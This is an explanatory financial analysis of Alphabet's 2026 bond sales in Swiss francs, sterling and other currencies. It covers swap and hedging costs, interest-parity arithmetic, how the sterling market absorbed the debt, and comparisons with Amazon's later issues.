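Some of the foreign markets are also too small to replace Alphabet's dollar borrowing, though they can supplement it. AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026) reported that early orders for the Hong Kong dollar bonds exceeded HK$24 billion, HK$12.78 billion of which came from the banks arranging the sale. In Singapore, the arranging banks accounted for almost a third of orders.

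### Did it keep the price down?

Alphabet paid more to borrow in dollars in August than in February. It first offered its longest dollar bond at 155 basis points over Treasuries and sold it at 130, compared with around 95 for the 40-year bond in February. The difference of about 35 basis points cost about $3.5 million a year on each $1 billion borrowed. Alphabet also had to offer a new-issue concession, which is a higher yield than that on a company's existing bonds.

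Borrowing abroad may still have helped. If Alphabet had raised the whole $80.8 billion in dollars, it would have sold 80% more dollar bonds in nine months than it did, and the August spread might have been even wider, though nobody can observe that alternative. Investors had also become more doubtful about AI spending, and Dina writes that Alphabet's own larger budget helped to set off a fall in technology bonds in July. Spreading sales across currencies may help with an excess of bonds, but it does little to reassure lenders who doubt that the data centres will pay off.

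Other companies' dollar sales suggest that supply was part of the problem. When Meta sold $25 billion of bonds on 30 April, it paid higher spreads on nearly all six tranches than in October, and peak orders were lower. Amazon's $25 billion sale in July drew weaker demand than its past sales.

In May Alphabet also paid wider spreads on its euro bonds than it had in November 2025 at the same maturities, and its average new-issue concession rose from 7.8 to 8.8 basis points. The extra basis point amounts to only €0.9 million a year on €9 billion. Ian Horn, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Muzinich, told Bloomberg that investors were being paid for concerns about how the market would absorb the bonds, which was "not reflective necessarily of the credit fundamentals".

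### Who followed Alphabet?

Amazon also sold bonds in Swiss francs and sterling. In May it sold CHF 2.82 billion of bonds in six tranches, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sells Swiss Franc Bond Offering in Record Six Parts*, and in September it raised £4.25 billion in its first sterling sale. It had set a record in the euro corporate bond market in March, with €14.5 billion. In June it raised C$14 billion, according to Reuters' *Amazon issues record-setting Canadian dollar-denominated corporate bond deal* (2026), beating the Canadian record that Alphabet had set a month earlier.

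The sterling sale was Amazon's first bond sale of any kind after its weak sale of dollar bonds in July, according to KSL's *Amazon will raise $5.8 billion in first sterling bond sale*. This timing is consistent with Amazon waiting before borrowing more from its dollar lenders.

The other hyperscalers have been slower to borrow in currencies other than the dollar. Vogel cites Microsoft's $25 billion raise in late October as an example of heavy issuance in the US. Meta was reportedly considering a large euro bond sale in early November. Neither company is known to have sold bonds in sterling or francs during 2026.

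As more of these companies borrow abroad, the advantage of doing so should shrink. The European Central Bank warned in September that hyperscalers could crowd out other euro-area borrowers and raise their costs. Alphabet and Amazon bonds already make up around 3.5% of the Swiss corporate index, according to a fund manager quoted by Morningstar.

Amazon paid higher spreads over gilts on its sterling bonds than Alphabet had in February, at 53 basis points on the three-year bond and 75 on the six-year bond, compared with 45 and 55 for Alphabet. Orders for Amazon's bonds fell from about £12 billion to £10.65 billion as the banks narrowed the spreads, according to Business Quarter's *Amazon raises £4.25bn in sterling bond debut* (2026). Hodgson's argument that latecomers face a more crowded market would explain the higher spreads, but so would Amazon's slightly lower credit rating and a general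 rise in investors' caution about AI debt since February.

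## Is franc debt at about 1% cheaper than dollar debt at about 5%?

Franc debt is probably only slightly cheaper, if at all. Alphabet pays an average coupon of 1.06% on the Swiss franc bonds, 4.80% on the dollar bonds it sold a day earlier and 5.31% on the sterling bonds. But each debt is in a different currency, so if the franc rises against the dollar, Alphabet needs more dollars to repay the same franc loan. It can fix the exchange rate in advance, but that costs nearly as much as the lower interest rate saves.

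The franc loans also run for ten years on average, compared with 15 for the dollar loans and 31 for the sterling loans, and lenders usually want more interest on longer loans. Alphabet's 15-year franc bond pays 1.58%, so the shorter franc terms explain roughly half a percentage point of the 3.74-point gap between the average franc and dollar rates. Most of the rest comes from lower interest rates in Switzerland. Sterling looks expensive mainly because so much of the sterling debt is due in 2058 or later. Alphabet's 32-year sterling bond has a coupon of 5.875%, close to the 5.75% on its 40-year dollar bond.

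### What a rising franc would cost

The three-year bonds are the easiest to compare, because Alphabet sold one in each currency. Investors bought the dollar bond at a yield of 3.829%. It pays interest twice a year, so the annual equivalent is about 3.87%. The franc bond pays 0.427%.

Suppose Alphabet changes the francs into dollars when it receives them, does nothing about the exchange rate, and buys francs whenever it has to pay its lenders. If the franc rises by a steady g a year, the loan costs Alphabet the following in dollars:

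(1 + 0.427%) × (1 + g) − 1

This equals 3.87% when g is about 3.4%. Over three years, the rise that wipes out the saving is:

(1.0387 / 1.00427)³ − 1 ≈ 10.6%

Bloomberg's figure of $3.95 billion for the whole issue implies that a franc cost about $1.293 in February, so the break-even price is about $1.43. On the three-year bond, which has a face value of CHF 905 million, borrowing in francs saves about $40 million a year in interest, but at $1.43 Alphabet would need $124 million more to repay the principal. Longer bonds have a higher break-even price. If the interest gap were the same on a ten-year bond, the franc would have to rise by about 40% to cancel the saving.

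A 10.6% rise in the franc over three years would not be unusual. The franc cost about $1.08 in February 2023 and rose nearly 20% in the three years before the sale.

So far, the exchange rate has moved in Alphabet's favour. Alphabet valued the franc bonds at $3.77 billion at the end of June, about $180 million less than in February. That drop, in less than five months, is larger than a full year's difference in interest between franc and dollar debt on the whole issue. The rate could move just as far in the other direction.

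One reason investors accept such low interest in francs is that they expect the franc to rise. Economists call the simplest version of this idea uncovered interest parity. It predicts that a currency will rise, on average, by just enough to cancel its lower interest rate. With S as today's price of a franc in dollars, i as the annual interest rate in each currency and T as the number of years:

expected future price = S × ((1 + i in dollars) / (1 + i in francs))^T

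The theory does not fit past exchange rates well. Currencies with low interest rates have on average risen by less than it predicts, so borrowing in them without hedging has often saved money. But the losses can be severe. Many households in Poland and Hungary took out franc mortgages in the 2000s for their low interest rates, and the franc's later rise left some of them owing more than their homes were worth. A company that borrows this way takes on exchange-rate risk, and any profit is its reward for doing so.

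### How a swap turns francs into dollars

Alphabet can avoid the bet with a cross-currency swap, a contract that exchanges payments in one currency for payments in another over several years. The table shows how a swap with a bank would work for the three-year franc bond. Amounts are in millions, with a plus for money Alphabet receives and a minus for money it pays. The interest rates behind the dollar payments are invented but probably close to those of February 2026.

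| | Bondholders, CHF | Bank, CHF | Bank, $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | +905 | −905 | +1,170 |
| After one year | −3.9 | +3.9 | −43.9 |
| After two years | −3.9 | +3.9 | −43.9 |
| After three years | −908.9 | +908.9 | −1,213.9 |

The franc columns cancel out in every row, which leaves Alphabet with a dollar loan. It receives $1,170 million, pays $43.9 million a year and repays the $1,170 million at the end. The last payment uses the exchange rate from the first day, so Alphabet owes the same number of dollars whether a franc then costs $1.10 or $1.60.

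But the interest rate on this dollar loan is 3.75%. The bank has to get the dollars somewhere, and it will not lend them at Swiss interest rates.

The same logic sets the price of a forward contract, an agreement to exchange currencies on a future date at a price fixed today. Say that interest rates are 3.4% in dollars and 0.1% in francs, and that banks offer to sell francs in three years at today's price of $1.293. A trader could then do the following:

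1. Borrow CHF 100 for three years, change it into $129.30 and lend the dollars at 3.4%.
2. Agree today to buy the CHF 100.30 needed to repay the loan, for $129.69.
3. Collect $142.94 after three years, pay the $129.69 and keep $13.25 without having taken any exchange-rate risk.

Traders would rush to do this, and their purchases would push up the forward price until the profit was gone. That happens at:

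F = S × ((1 + i in dollars) / (1 + i in francs))^T = 1.293 × (1.034 / 1.001)³ ≈ $1.425

This rule is called covered interest parity. Its formula looks like the uncovered version, but it uses F, the exchange rate Alphabet can lock in today with a forward contract, instead of a forecast of the future exchange rate. A swap is in effect a bundle of forward contracts, so the same rule determines its cost.

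In this example, the forward price of the franc is 10.2% above today's price, while Alphabet's break-even is 10.6%. The difference is worth about 12 basis points a year, or $1.4 million on the three-year bond, and is all that remains of an apparent saving of $40 million a year.

### The basis and the cost in dollars

In practice, covered interest parity does not hold exactly. The trade above takes up space on a bank's balance sheet, and regulators require banks to hold capital against it, so banks stop trading before the gap has closed. What is left is the cross-currency basis, the gap between the cost of a currency obtained through swaps and its cost in its own money market. If dollars obtained through swaps cost an extra x a year, the forward price becomes:

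F = S × ((1 + i in dollars + x) / (1 + i in francs))^T

According to *Credit Migration and Covered Interest Rate Parity* (Liao, 2020), the rule held closely before 2008, but large gaps opened in the financial crisis and remained in 2017. Traders usually quote the basis with the opposite sign, so a negative number in a market report means dollars are expensive. In the example, an x of 12 basis points would cancel Alphabet's saving, and a higher x would make the franc bond more expensive than the dollar bond.

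The next table repeats the calculation for all three currencies, before adjusting for the basis and again with invented swap rates. A swap rate is the fixed rate banks exchange for a floating short-term rate in the same currency. It serves here as the nearly risk-free rate.

| Three-year bonds | Dollars | Francs | Sterling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual yield | 3.87% | 0.43% | 4.18% |
| Swap rate (invented) | 3.40% | 0.10% | 3.60% |
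| Spread over the swap rate | 0.47% | 0.33% | 0.58% |
| The same spread paid in dollars | 0.47% | 0.35% | 0.57% |
| Cost in dollars | 3.87% | 3.75% | 3.97% |

The cost in dollars is the dollar swap rate plus the converted spread. The franc spread grows slightly in the conversion because Swiss interest rates are lower, so future payments in francs are discounted less than future payments in dollars.

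The general level of Swiss interest rates barely affects the comparison. Borrowing in francs is cheaper only if franc lenders ask for a smaller spread than dollar lenders and the basis does not cancel out the difference.

The result is fragile because it depends on a few hundredths of a percentage point. The franc swap rate of 0.10% is plausible, since the German state bond described earlier implies a five-year rate of about 0.23%. But if the three-year rate was zero, the franc bond would cost 3.86% in dollars and the saving would nearly vanish. The costs of selling the bonds also affect the comparison. Alphabet reports an effective interest rate of 0.52% on its cheapest franc debt, nine basis points above the coupon, while the banks' fee on the three-year sterling bond adds only about five.

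Sterling debt is more expensive than dollar debt in the table. The actual spread over government debt was also higher in sterling, at 45 basis points against 27 in dollars, but this is weaker evidence because investors may value gilts and Treasuries differently for reasons unrelated to Alphabet.

Swaps also work less well for the longest bonds. Each side depends on the other to keep paying, and a large move in the exchange rate can leave one side owing the other a large sum long before the contract ends. Banks and companies limit this risk by handing over collateral as the amount owed grows. Few banks would quote a price for a swap that lasts until 2126, so Alphabet could probably exchange only the first few decades of interest on its 100-year bond.

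### Do companies save money this way?

Swapping euro debt into dollars cancels the benefit of lower euro interest rates, so a US company saves only through a gap in credit spreads that the cross-currency basis does not cancel. Morningstar, explaining the appeal of the European market, may be right that US companies can get dollars more cheaply this way, but it is wrong to attribute the saving to the difference in interest rates.

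Liao gives an example of such a gap. In November 2014, the US phone company AT&T had a 15-year dollar bond with a spread of 203 basis points and a euro bond of similar maturity with a spread of 129. The two bonds had the same rating and the same claim on the company. The euro bond looks 74 basis points cheaper before counting the cost of swapping euros into dollars.

To find out whether AT&T was typical, Liao studied more than 35,000 corporate bonds in seven currencies, including sterling and francs, from 2004 to 2016. He estimated how much of each bond's spread was due to its issuer, maturity and rating, and attributed the rest to its currency. In 2016 the currency effect made euro spreads more than 70 basis points lower than dollar spreads.

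Most of that advantage disappeared after hedging, because dollars obtained through swaps were expensive at the same times that euro spreads were low. Liao adds the two together in what he calls the corporate basis. For francs it would be:

corporate basis = (franc spread − dollar spread) + x

In the invented example it is 35 − 47 + 0 = −12 basis points. When the spread gap and x both exceeded 20 basis points in his data, the corporate basis was only about a quarter as large as either. A company that saw a 40-point gap in spreads could therefore expect to save about ten basis points. On all of Alphabet's franc bonds, that would be about $4 million a year.

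The two gaps offset each other partly because companies exploit them. When many US companies sell euro bonds and swap the money into dollars, the extra bonds push up euro spreads and the extra demand for swaps pushes up the price of dollars. Both effects reduce the saving for the next company. Liao estimates that the corporate basis explains up to 34% of the variation in borrowing between currency areas. He also found that gaps closed further when companies had a lot of old debt to refinance. Companies cannot easily time the repayment of old debt to suit today's spreads, so this is better evidence than a simple correlation that borrowing closes the gaps.

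Hedged borrowing abroad is common. Liao searched the annual reports of S&P 500 companies and found that about 40% had issued foreign debt and hedged the currency risk. He also cites McBrady and Schill (2007), who found that governments and their agencies choose currencies opportunistically too.

These are averages for many borrowers over a period that ended a decade before Alphabet's sale, and a company unusually popular with investors could do better. The Dutch bank ING (2025) judged that US companies could still save by borrowing in euros and hedging, because the basis was low and the gap between dollar and euro spreads was widening.

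Alphabet's size is a disadvantage, however. Liao found that large bond sales across currencies moved the basis, and Alphabet's record sales may have done the same. The big technology companies are now large enough to affect prices in euros too. They issue just under 10% of new bonds from non-financial companies (ECB, 2026), and their share of euro borrowing by US companies almost doubled between 2025 and 2026.

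Franc debt at 3.9% in dollars could have been a good deal for Alphabet, even though the three-year dollar bond yielded 3.87%, if selling more dollar bonds would have raised the yield on all of them.

### Debt as a hedge

Alphabet does not have to swap all its foreign debt into dollars. Risk.net's *US corporates tap euros for cheap debt and FX hedging* reports that US companies also borrow in euros to protect the value of their assets abroad. Accountants call this a net investment hedge, in which currency gains and losses on debt or a derivative offset those on a company's foreign subsidiaries.

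Suppose a British subsidiary of Alphabet has net assets of £1 billion, meaning its buildings, servers and cash minus its debts. At $1.36 to the pound, they add $1,360 million to Alphabet's accounts. If the pound falls to $1.30, they add only $1,300 million, and Alphabet has lost $60 million. But if Alphabet also owes £1 billion on sterling bonds, the dollar value of that debt also falls by $60 million. If the pound rises, the net assets and the debt grow by the same amount in dollars.

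US accounting rules let Alphabet designate the debt as a hedge and record changes in the value of both the debt and the subsidiary in shareholders' equity, outside its quarterly profit. Without the designation, the $60 million gain on the debt would count as profit, but the loss on the subsidiary would not.

In exchange for this protection, Alphabet gives up any currency gain on its foreign assets, so the low coupon is not a pure saving. Alphabet could also hedge by borrowing dollars and agreeing to sell the foreign currency forward. If interest rates are lower in that currency than in dollars, the forward price is above today's price, and Alphabet earns the difference.

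Alphabet already does this on a large scale. In the first half of 2026, it earned $125 million from the part of its net investment derivatives that it excludes when testing whether a hedge works. That part is normally mostly this interest gap. The derivatives covered between $11.5 billion and $14.2 billion, so Alphabet earned about 1.9% a year on them, roughly what you would expect if it was mainly selling low-rate currencies such as the euro and yen forward.

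### What Alphabet's accounts reveal

At the end of 2025, when all its foreign-currency bonds were in euros, Alphabet designated nearly all of them as hedges. By June 2026, the share was about half. The table gives the amounts in billions of dollars, with bonds at face value and hedges at their slightly lower value in the accounts.

| End of month | Foreign-currency bonds | Designated as hedges | Share |
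|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 99% |
| March 2026 | 26.4 | 19.6 | 74% |
| June 2026 | 45.9 | 23.8 | 52% |

The amount designated as a hedge rose by $4.2 billion in the first quarter. The new sterling and franc bonds were worth $11.1 billion at the end of March. The older euro bonds lost about $0.3 billion in dollar value as the dollar rose. If Alphabet kept all the euro bonds in the hedge, it must have added about $4.5 billion of the new bonds, or 40% of them.

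Alphabet does not break this amount down by currency. The amount is larger than the whole franc issue, so at least some of it was sterling. If all of it was sterling, Alphabet designated about 60% of the sterling bonds.

Alphabet recorded a currency gain of $440 million on its designated debt in the first quarter, about $320 million of it from the euro bonds. The other $120 million is 2.7% of $4.5 billion. Both the pound and the franc fell by about 3% against the dollar between the sale and the end of March, so either could have produced that remaining gain.

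Alphabet's list of its main currency risks makes sterling more likely. In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet lists the Australian dollar, the British pound, the Canadian dollar, the euro and the yen as its main currency exposures. It has since sold bonds in all five. The Swiss franc is not on the list, and neither are the Hong Kong and Singapore dollars in which Alphabet borrowed in November.

A company can designate debt as a net investment hedge only up to the value of its net assets in that currency. Alphabet probably has much less than CHF 3 billion of net assets in francs, or the franc would be a strong candidate for the list. It also has large costs in francs, because Google employs several thousand people in Zurich. If the franc rises, both their salaries and the repayments on franc debt would cost more in dollars. Alphabet therefore had more reason to swap its franc bonds into dollars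 than to swap its sterling bonds.

The franc's movements are little help in working out what Alphabet did with the money, because a bond sale like this can push the currency either way. The franc rose while the banks were preparing the sale, and Howes reports in *Swiss Franc All-time Highs on Alphabet Bond Offer* that analysts at Société Générale thought the bonds were the most likely cause. Foreign investors may have pushed it up by buying francs to pay for the bonds. But Swiss investors already had francs, and if Alphabet wanted dollars, it would have to sell the francs it raised, which would push the currency down.

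### Was the rest of the debt exposed?

At the end of June, Alphabet had about $22 billion of foreign-currency bonds outside its formal hedges. It does not say how much of this it swapped into dollars. It mentions cross-currency swaps only for hedging its investments in subsidiaries. Those swaps turn dollar debt into foreign-currency debt, the opposite of the franc swap above.

Judging by its profits, Alphabet seems to have offset much of the risk. The dollar's rise reduced the value of its foreign bonds by an estimated $1.4 billion in the first half of 2026, based on their dollar values at the time of each sale. Alphabet recorded $804 million of that on designated debt. The remaining $600 million or so should have appeared in its profit as a currency gain, but Alphabet reported a net currency loss of $14 million for the half-year.

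Currency derivatives outside the formal hedges lost $781 million over the same period, which would explain what offset the gain. If they lost money because the dollar rose, they would make money when it falls, which is what a company with foreign-currency debt needs.

This evidence is only circumstantial, since the net figure also includes currency changes on Alphabet's foreign cash, unpaid bills and European fines. The total face value of these derivatives fell from $56.1 billion in December to $54.4 billion in June. New swaps on $22 billion of bonds would have increased it, unless a similar amount of older contracts expired.

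The length of the contracts also matters. A three-year swap fixes the dollar cost of the three-year franc bond until Alphabet repays it. If Alphabet instead kept renewing forward contracts of a few months, it would be protected against exchange-rate changes but would pay the gap between US and Swiss short-term interest rates at each renewal. This would cost less than the swap if US rates fell faster than investors expected, and more if they rose.

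Even without protection, the currency risk would be manageable for a company of Alphabet's size. If the dollar fell 10% against all these currencies, the $22 billion of debt would grow by about $2.2 billion, or 5% of Alphabet's second-quarter operating income. Half of Alphabet's revenue comes from customers outside the United States, and much of that would also be worth more in dollars.

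## How did the sterling market absorb £5.5 billion?

Investors bought all five bonds in a day. On all but the 100-year bond, Alphabet paid a smaller spread than companies with similar credit ratings usually pay. Other sterling borrowers' costs hardly moved. But Amazon paid clearly more when it followed in September, so demand for technology companies' debt was probably smaller than the February orders implied.

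### Who buys sterling corporate bonds?

Companies sell roughly £50 billion of sterling bonds a year, according to the pensions journalist Bradley Gerrard, so Alphabet sold more than a tenth of a normal year's total in one day. The sale made it the UK's fifth-largest issuer of investment-grade corporate bonds. A fund manager quoted in City AM's *Google’s 100-year bond ‘plays into’ AI bubble fears* says that Alphabet's £30 billion of orders exceeded all the senior sterling bonds that companies sold in 2025. If so, the £5.5 billion sale equalled more than 18% of that year's senior total.

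The stock of existing bonds is also modest. *How AI's biggest names are reshaping investment grade credit* (Chilvers, 2026) puts Alphabet at more than 1.4% of the UK corporate bond market, which implies a market of just under £400 billion.

Asset managers, insurers and pension funds own most of these bonds. Asset managers invest for savers and institutions, who usually judge them against a bond index. Insurers and pension funds have promised people an income, often for decades, so they want bonds that pay out on a similar schedule.

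Suppose an insurer owes a pensioner £100 in 15 years. If it can lock in 5.5% a year, the coupon on Alphabet's 2041 bond, it needs about £44.80 today. If it buys three-year bonds at 4.125% instead, and rates have dropped to 3.5% when it reinvests, the £44.80 grows to only about £76.

British rules give insurers another reason to hold corporate bonds. An insurer must own enough assets to cover the present value of the annuities it has promised. It normally calculates that value with a nearly risk-free interest rate. Under a rule called the matching adjustment, an insurer that holds bonds whose payments match the annuities may add the bonds' spread to that rate, minus a deduction for the risk of defaults and downgrades. The higher rate lowers the present value of the annuities, so the insurer needs fewer assets to cover them.

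Annuities with a duration of 10 fall in value by roughly 10% when the interest rate used to value them rises by one percentage point. For an insurer with £100 million of these annuities, an adjustment that increases the rate by 0.3 points reduces the amount needed to cover them by about £3 million. Early repayment of a bond would break its match with the annuities, so the make-whole price on Alphabet's bonds is valuable to such insurers.

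Defined-benefit pension schemes, which promise an income based on salary and years of service, used to be the natural buyers of very long bonds. Most private-sector schemes no longer admit new members, and Rob Skelton of the consultancy First Actuarial told Gerrard that their youngest members are now around 50. The payments these schemes still owe get closer every year, so the schemes need fewer very long bonds.

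Many of these schemes end in a buyout, in which the trustees pay an insurer to take over the pensions. A scheme preparing for a buyout typically holds a lot of gilts, while the insurer wants more corporate bonds, partly because of the matching adjustment. A buyout therefore tends to shift demand from gilts to corporate bonds. It does not extend the period over which the pensions are paid, so insurers that take over closed schemes still mostly need bonds lasting a few decades at most. That suits Alphabet's 2041 and 2058 bonds better than its 100-year one. Barry Jones, chief investment officer of the consultancy Isio, also found Alphabet's shorter bonds "more interesting".

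GlobalCapital's *What Alphabet's 100 year bond tells us about the credit cycle* (2026) describes a shortage of long-dated corporate debt in sterling. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026) argues that Alphabet came to London for long maturities, not for size. That fits the two longest bonds well but doesn't explain the rest of the sale. Alphabet has to repay £2 billion, or 36% of the total, by 2032, and it could have borrowed for three or six years in almost any large market.

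### How the sale grew during the day

According to the credit news service 9fin, gilt yields jumped on Monday 9 February as pressure grew on the prime minister, Keir Starmer, to resign, but this had little effect on Alphabet's sterling deal the next day. Higher gilt yields raise the coupon on a new sterling bond, and sudden moves can make investors wary of committing to long bonds. It probably helped that all of Monday's dollar bonds had already risen in price.

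The banks first expected to sell £4.5 billion, according to a Bloomberg report in Gulf Times (2026). Later that day, Bloomberg reported the final size and a larger order book. The last row of the table is calculated by subtraction.

| £ billions | Earlier report | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the sale | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| All orders | 24 | 30 |
| Orders for the 100-year bond | 5.75 | 9.5 |
| Orders for the other four bonds | 18.25 | 20.5 |

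More than 60% of the additional orders were for the 100-year bond. Demand for the other four bonds was strong, but less spectacular than the headlines about the 100-year bond suggested. They drew orders of about 4.6 times the £4.5 billion on sale, the same ratio as Alphabet's dollar sale in August.

The figure of £30 billion in orders dates from late in the sale, since the Bloomberg report that gives it also gives the final spreads on the shortest and longest bonds. Some investors surely still ordered more than they wanted, and on average investors received only about 18% of what they ordered.

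Amazon's £4.25 billion sale in September shows how far banks can narrow spreads in this market. The opening figures are approximate and come from The Next Web's *Amazon sells its first sterling bonds, taking 2026 borrowing past $92bn* (2026). The final figures come from Bahceli's *Amazon set to raise over $5 billion in first sterling bond sale*.

| Amazon bond | First guidance (basis points) | Final spread (basis points) | Narrowing (basis points) |
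|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 70 | 53 | 17 |
| 6 years | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| 12 years | 105 | 90 | 15 |
| 19 years | 110 | 93 | 17 |

The narrower spreads save Amazon about £6.8 million a year, if it was really prepared to pay the opening spreads. Narrowing them reduced its orders by about 11%.

### The old record

The previous record for a sterling corporate bond sale was £3 billion, which National Grid, the company that runs much of Britain's energy network, raised in four parts in 2016. Alphabet's sale was 83% larger, or about 30% larger after adjusting for the roughly 40% rise in consumer prices since then.

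National Grid's sale was also easier in some ways. British fund managers knew the company well, and it sold its bonds in the year the Bank of England started a programme to buy up to £10 billion of corporate bonds to lower companies' borrowing costs. Alphabet was new to the sterling market and sold its bonds without the support of such a programme.

### Did Alphabet get a good price?

Alphabet paid 45 basis points over gilts on the three-year bond, 55 on the six-year bond, and no more than 60 on the 15-year and 32-year bonds. Other AA-rated companies usually pay 60 to 70, according to Royal London Asset Management's *Fixed Income Fund Commentary* (2026). Moody's rates Alphabet Aa2 and S&P rates it AA+, which puts it in the same group, and it paid slightly less than most of the others. The comparison is rough because spreads usually rise with maturity and Royal London gives a single range.

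Royal London used that range to explain why one of its funds had bought Alphabet's debt at around 120 basis points. Only the 100-year bond paid that much, so we can learn little about the other four bonds from the fund manager's enthusiasm.

The six-year bond is the easiest to compare with the wider market because its duration at issue, about 5.1, was close to that of the iBoxx Sterling Non-Gilts index, which was 5.45 at the end of 2025 (Royal London Asset Management, *Royal London Corporate Bond Fund*, 2025). Royal London Asset Management's *Outlook 2026* gives the average spread on investment-grade sterling bonds as 77 basis points in September 2025, down from 86 in January. Alphabet's spread was about 22 basis points below that average, which is unsurprising because the typical borrower has a lower credit rating.

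Comparing sterling spreads with dollar spreads is harder. At three years, Alphabet paid 18 basis points more over gilts than over US Treasury bonds, but on its longest ordinary bonds it paid at least 35 basis points less. The next table splits each yield into the government bond yield and Alphabet's spread over it. For the long bonds, it approximates yields with coupons, converted to the twice-yearly basis on which both governments' bonds trade. For the 40-year dollar bond, it uses the 95 basis points that Euronews reported as the likely final spread.

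| Bond | Government yield | Alphabet's spread | Alphabet's yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, sterling | 3.7% | 0.45% | 4.1% |
| 3 years, dollars | 3.6% | 0.27% | 3.8% |
| 32 years, sterling | about 5.2% | up to 0.60% | 5.8% |
| 40 years, dollars | about 4.8% | about 0.95% | 5.8% |

Alphabet's long bonds yielded almost the same in sterling as in dollars. The spread over government bonds was smaller in sterling because the British government had to pay about 0.4 percentage points more to borrow than the American government. Investors may have expected higher interest rates or inflation in Britain, or they may have wanted compensation for the risks of its politics and public debt. Only the expectation of higher rates or inflation would raise Alphabet's sterling yield by as much as the government's, because Alphabet earns most of its money outside Britain.

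The low long-term spread is therefore weak evidence that British lenders trusted Alphabet more than American lenders did. A low spread is what you would expect if insurers and pension funds were competing for scarce long bonds.

### What happened to the bonds afterwards?

Part of the demand was still to come when the sale closed. Index providers usually add new bonds at the end of the month, and funds that track an index then have to buy them, whatever the price. On the day of the sale, Jack Daley, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour, told Bloomberg that the market "will be able to absorb this supply" and that demand would be large because a deal of this size would take up more of the index. A manager who is free to avoid Alphabet's bonds still takes a risk by not buying them, because the fund falls behind its index if they do well.

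Artemis (2026), which runs a sterling corporate bond fund, tried to profit from purchases by index funds. It bought the 100-year bond and sold it just before the end of February for what it calls a modest profit. Gilt yields fell that month, which would have raised the bond's price even without those purchases.

The sale did little visible damage to the wider market that month. European credit spreads rose by one basis point in the week of the sale, according to Golden in *EU Credit Weekly*. Other new bonds attracted fewer orders relative to their size than in any earlier week of the year, but the average new-issue concession was about zero, so issuers did not have to offer higher yields to find buyers. These figures cover European credit as a whole, not sterling alone. Royal London Asset Management also says global credit spreads widened slightly in February.

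In March war broke out in Iran and gilt prices fell sharply. Artemis's benchmark sterling corporate index lost 2.0% over the first quarter. Gilts fell again in the summer, with 30-year yields coming close to 6% in August and 10-year yields passing 5.3% by September, according to the investment firm Rathbones.

The yields on Amazon's sterling bonds, sold in September, can be used to estimate what Alphabet's sterling bonds were worth by then. Bahceli reports in *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first sterling bond sale* that Amazon's new bonds yielded about 5.2% at three years and 6.7% at 19 years. At those yields, Alphabet's 2029 bond would have been worth about £97.60 per £100 of face value and its 2058 bond about £89.30, with the 2032 and 2041 bonds in between. Actual prices were probably a little higher, because Alphabet has a better credit rating than Amazon.

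By September, someone who bought the 2058 bond in February had lost an estimated 11% on paper and earned roughly 3.4% in interest. Most of the loss came from a rise in gilt yields. The bond's estimated yield was about 0.8 percentage points higher than in February, and a wider spread over gilts could explain at most about 0.4 points of that, even if Alphabet's spread had risen to Amazon's 93 basis points.

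An insurer that holds the bond to match annuities has less reason to worry about this loss than an ordinary bond fund does, because the value of the insurer's promised payments also falls when interest rates rise.

### Did other borrowers pay more?

Other sterling borrowers seem to have paid only slightly more. In the index that Rathbones follows, the average spread on sterling corporate bonds rose from 80 basis points at the start of August to 83 at the end. It was 77 the previous September, though that figure comes from a different index provider. Between that September and August there was a war, a jump in government bond yields and a wave of technology debt, so Alphabet's share of the increase must be tiny.

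There is no good evidence that companies postponed their sales to make room for Alphabet. Artemis mentions only one new issue in March, from the French food company Danone, but the war explains a quiet month much better than Alphabet's sale does. Danone's bonds rose after the sale, and Artemis bought more of them in the market. Companies also sold sterling bonds in August, when Rathbones bought new ones from Macquarie and the Canadian lender Desjardins.

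Companies with pension schemes use the yield on high-quality corporate bonds to calculate the pension obligations in their annual reports, and few such bonds have very long maturities. Tim Marklew, a partner at the consultancy LCP, thinks Alphabet's 100-year bond has raised that yield a little, which reduces the reported obligations. If the yield rose by 0.02 percentage points, the reported obligations of a £1 billion scheme with a duration of 15 would fall by about £3 million.

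Higher corporate bond yields can also make buyouts cheaper, because the insurer earns more on the money it receives. But Skelton calls the effect on yields after Alphabet's sale "marginal".

The clearest change was in other hyperscalers' spreads. Amazon's spreads were 8 basis points higher than Alphabet's at three years and at least 30 higher at longer maturities, judging by Amazon's 12-year and 19-year bonds and Alphabet's 15-year and 32-year ones. The average sterling spread had barely changed, so a general loss of confidence in corporate debt explains little of the gap. Amazon's lower rating explains some of it, but TwentyFour also estimates that hyperscalers' spreads widened by around 30 basis points during the year.

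Final orders for Amazon's bonds were about 2.5 times the amount on sale, compared with five times for Alphabet's. Gordon Shannon, a partner at TwentyFour, put this down to investors' worries about how much the hyperscalers keep borrowing. He told Bahceli that demand "is not unlimited", seven months after his colleague Daley had been confident about the market's capacity.

### How much of the index is Alphabet?

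Alphabet's share of just over 1.4% understates its influence on the sterling market because its bonds are unusually long. Their average duration at issue, calculated from their coupons and maturities, was about 10, nearly twice the iBoxx index's 5.45. If spreads on all sterling bonds rose by the same amount, Alphabet would account for roughly 2.5% of the market's loss. If only Alphabet's spread rose, its bondholders would lose about £5.5 million for each basis point.

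The effect is stronger in funds that track only bonds with more than 15 years to run. Marklew and others warned that Alphabet could make up so much of these funds that a fall in its bonds would "distort" the results for long-dated debt as a whole. A pension scheme that bought such a fund to spread its risk could end up with more exposure to one technology company than it wanted.

Some managers prefer to hold less of this debt than its weight in the index. In *Should bond investors avoid the hyperscalers?*, Snowden of Artemis argues that these companies' bonds will probably do worse than the rest of the market because the companies will issue so many more. Snowden also sees little to gain if that forecast is wrong, since lower spreads could encourage the companies to sell their next bonds sooner, which would push spreads back up.

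This is a good argument against expecting large price gains, but it matters less to an insurer that plans to hold a bond until 2058 and mainly wants Alphabet to keep paying. So far, it also applies less to sterling than to dollars. Alphabet sold bonds in euros and Canadian dollars in both May and November, but it does not appear to have sold sterling bonds again by the end of November.

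## Why would anyone lend to Alphabet for 100 years?

For most lenders, the 100-year loan was close to a 30-year loan with a slightly higher interest rate. Alphabet's final repayment is so far away that it is worth almost nothing today, so nearly all of the bond's value comes from its interest payments. Others hoped to sell the bond at a profit within months.

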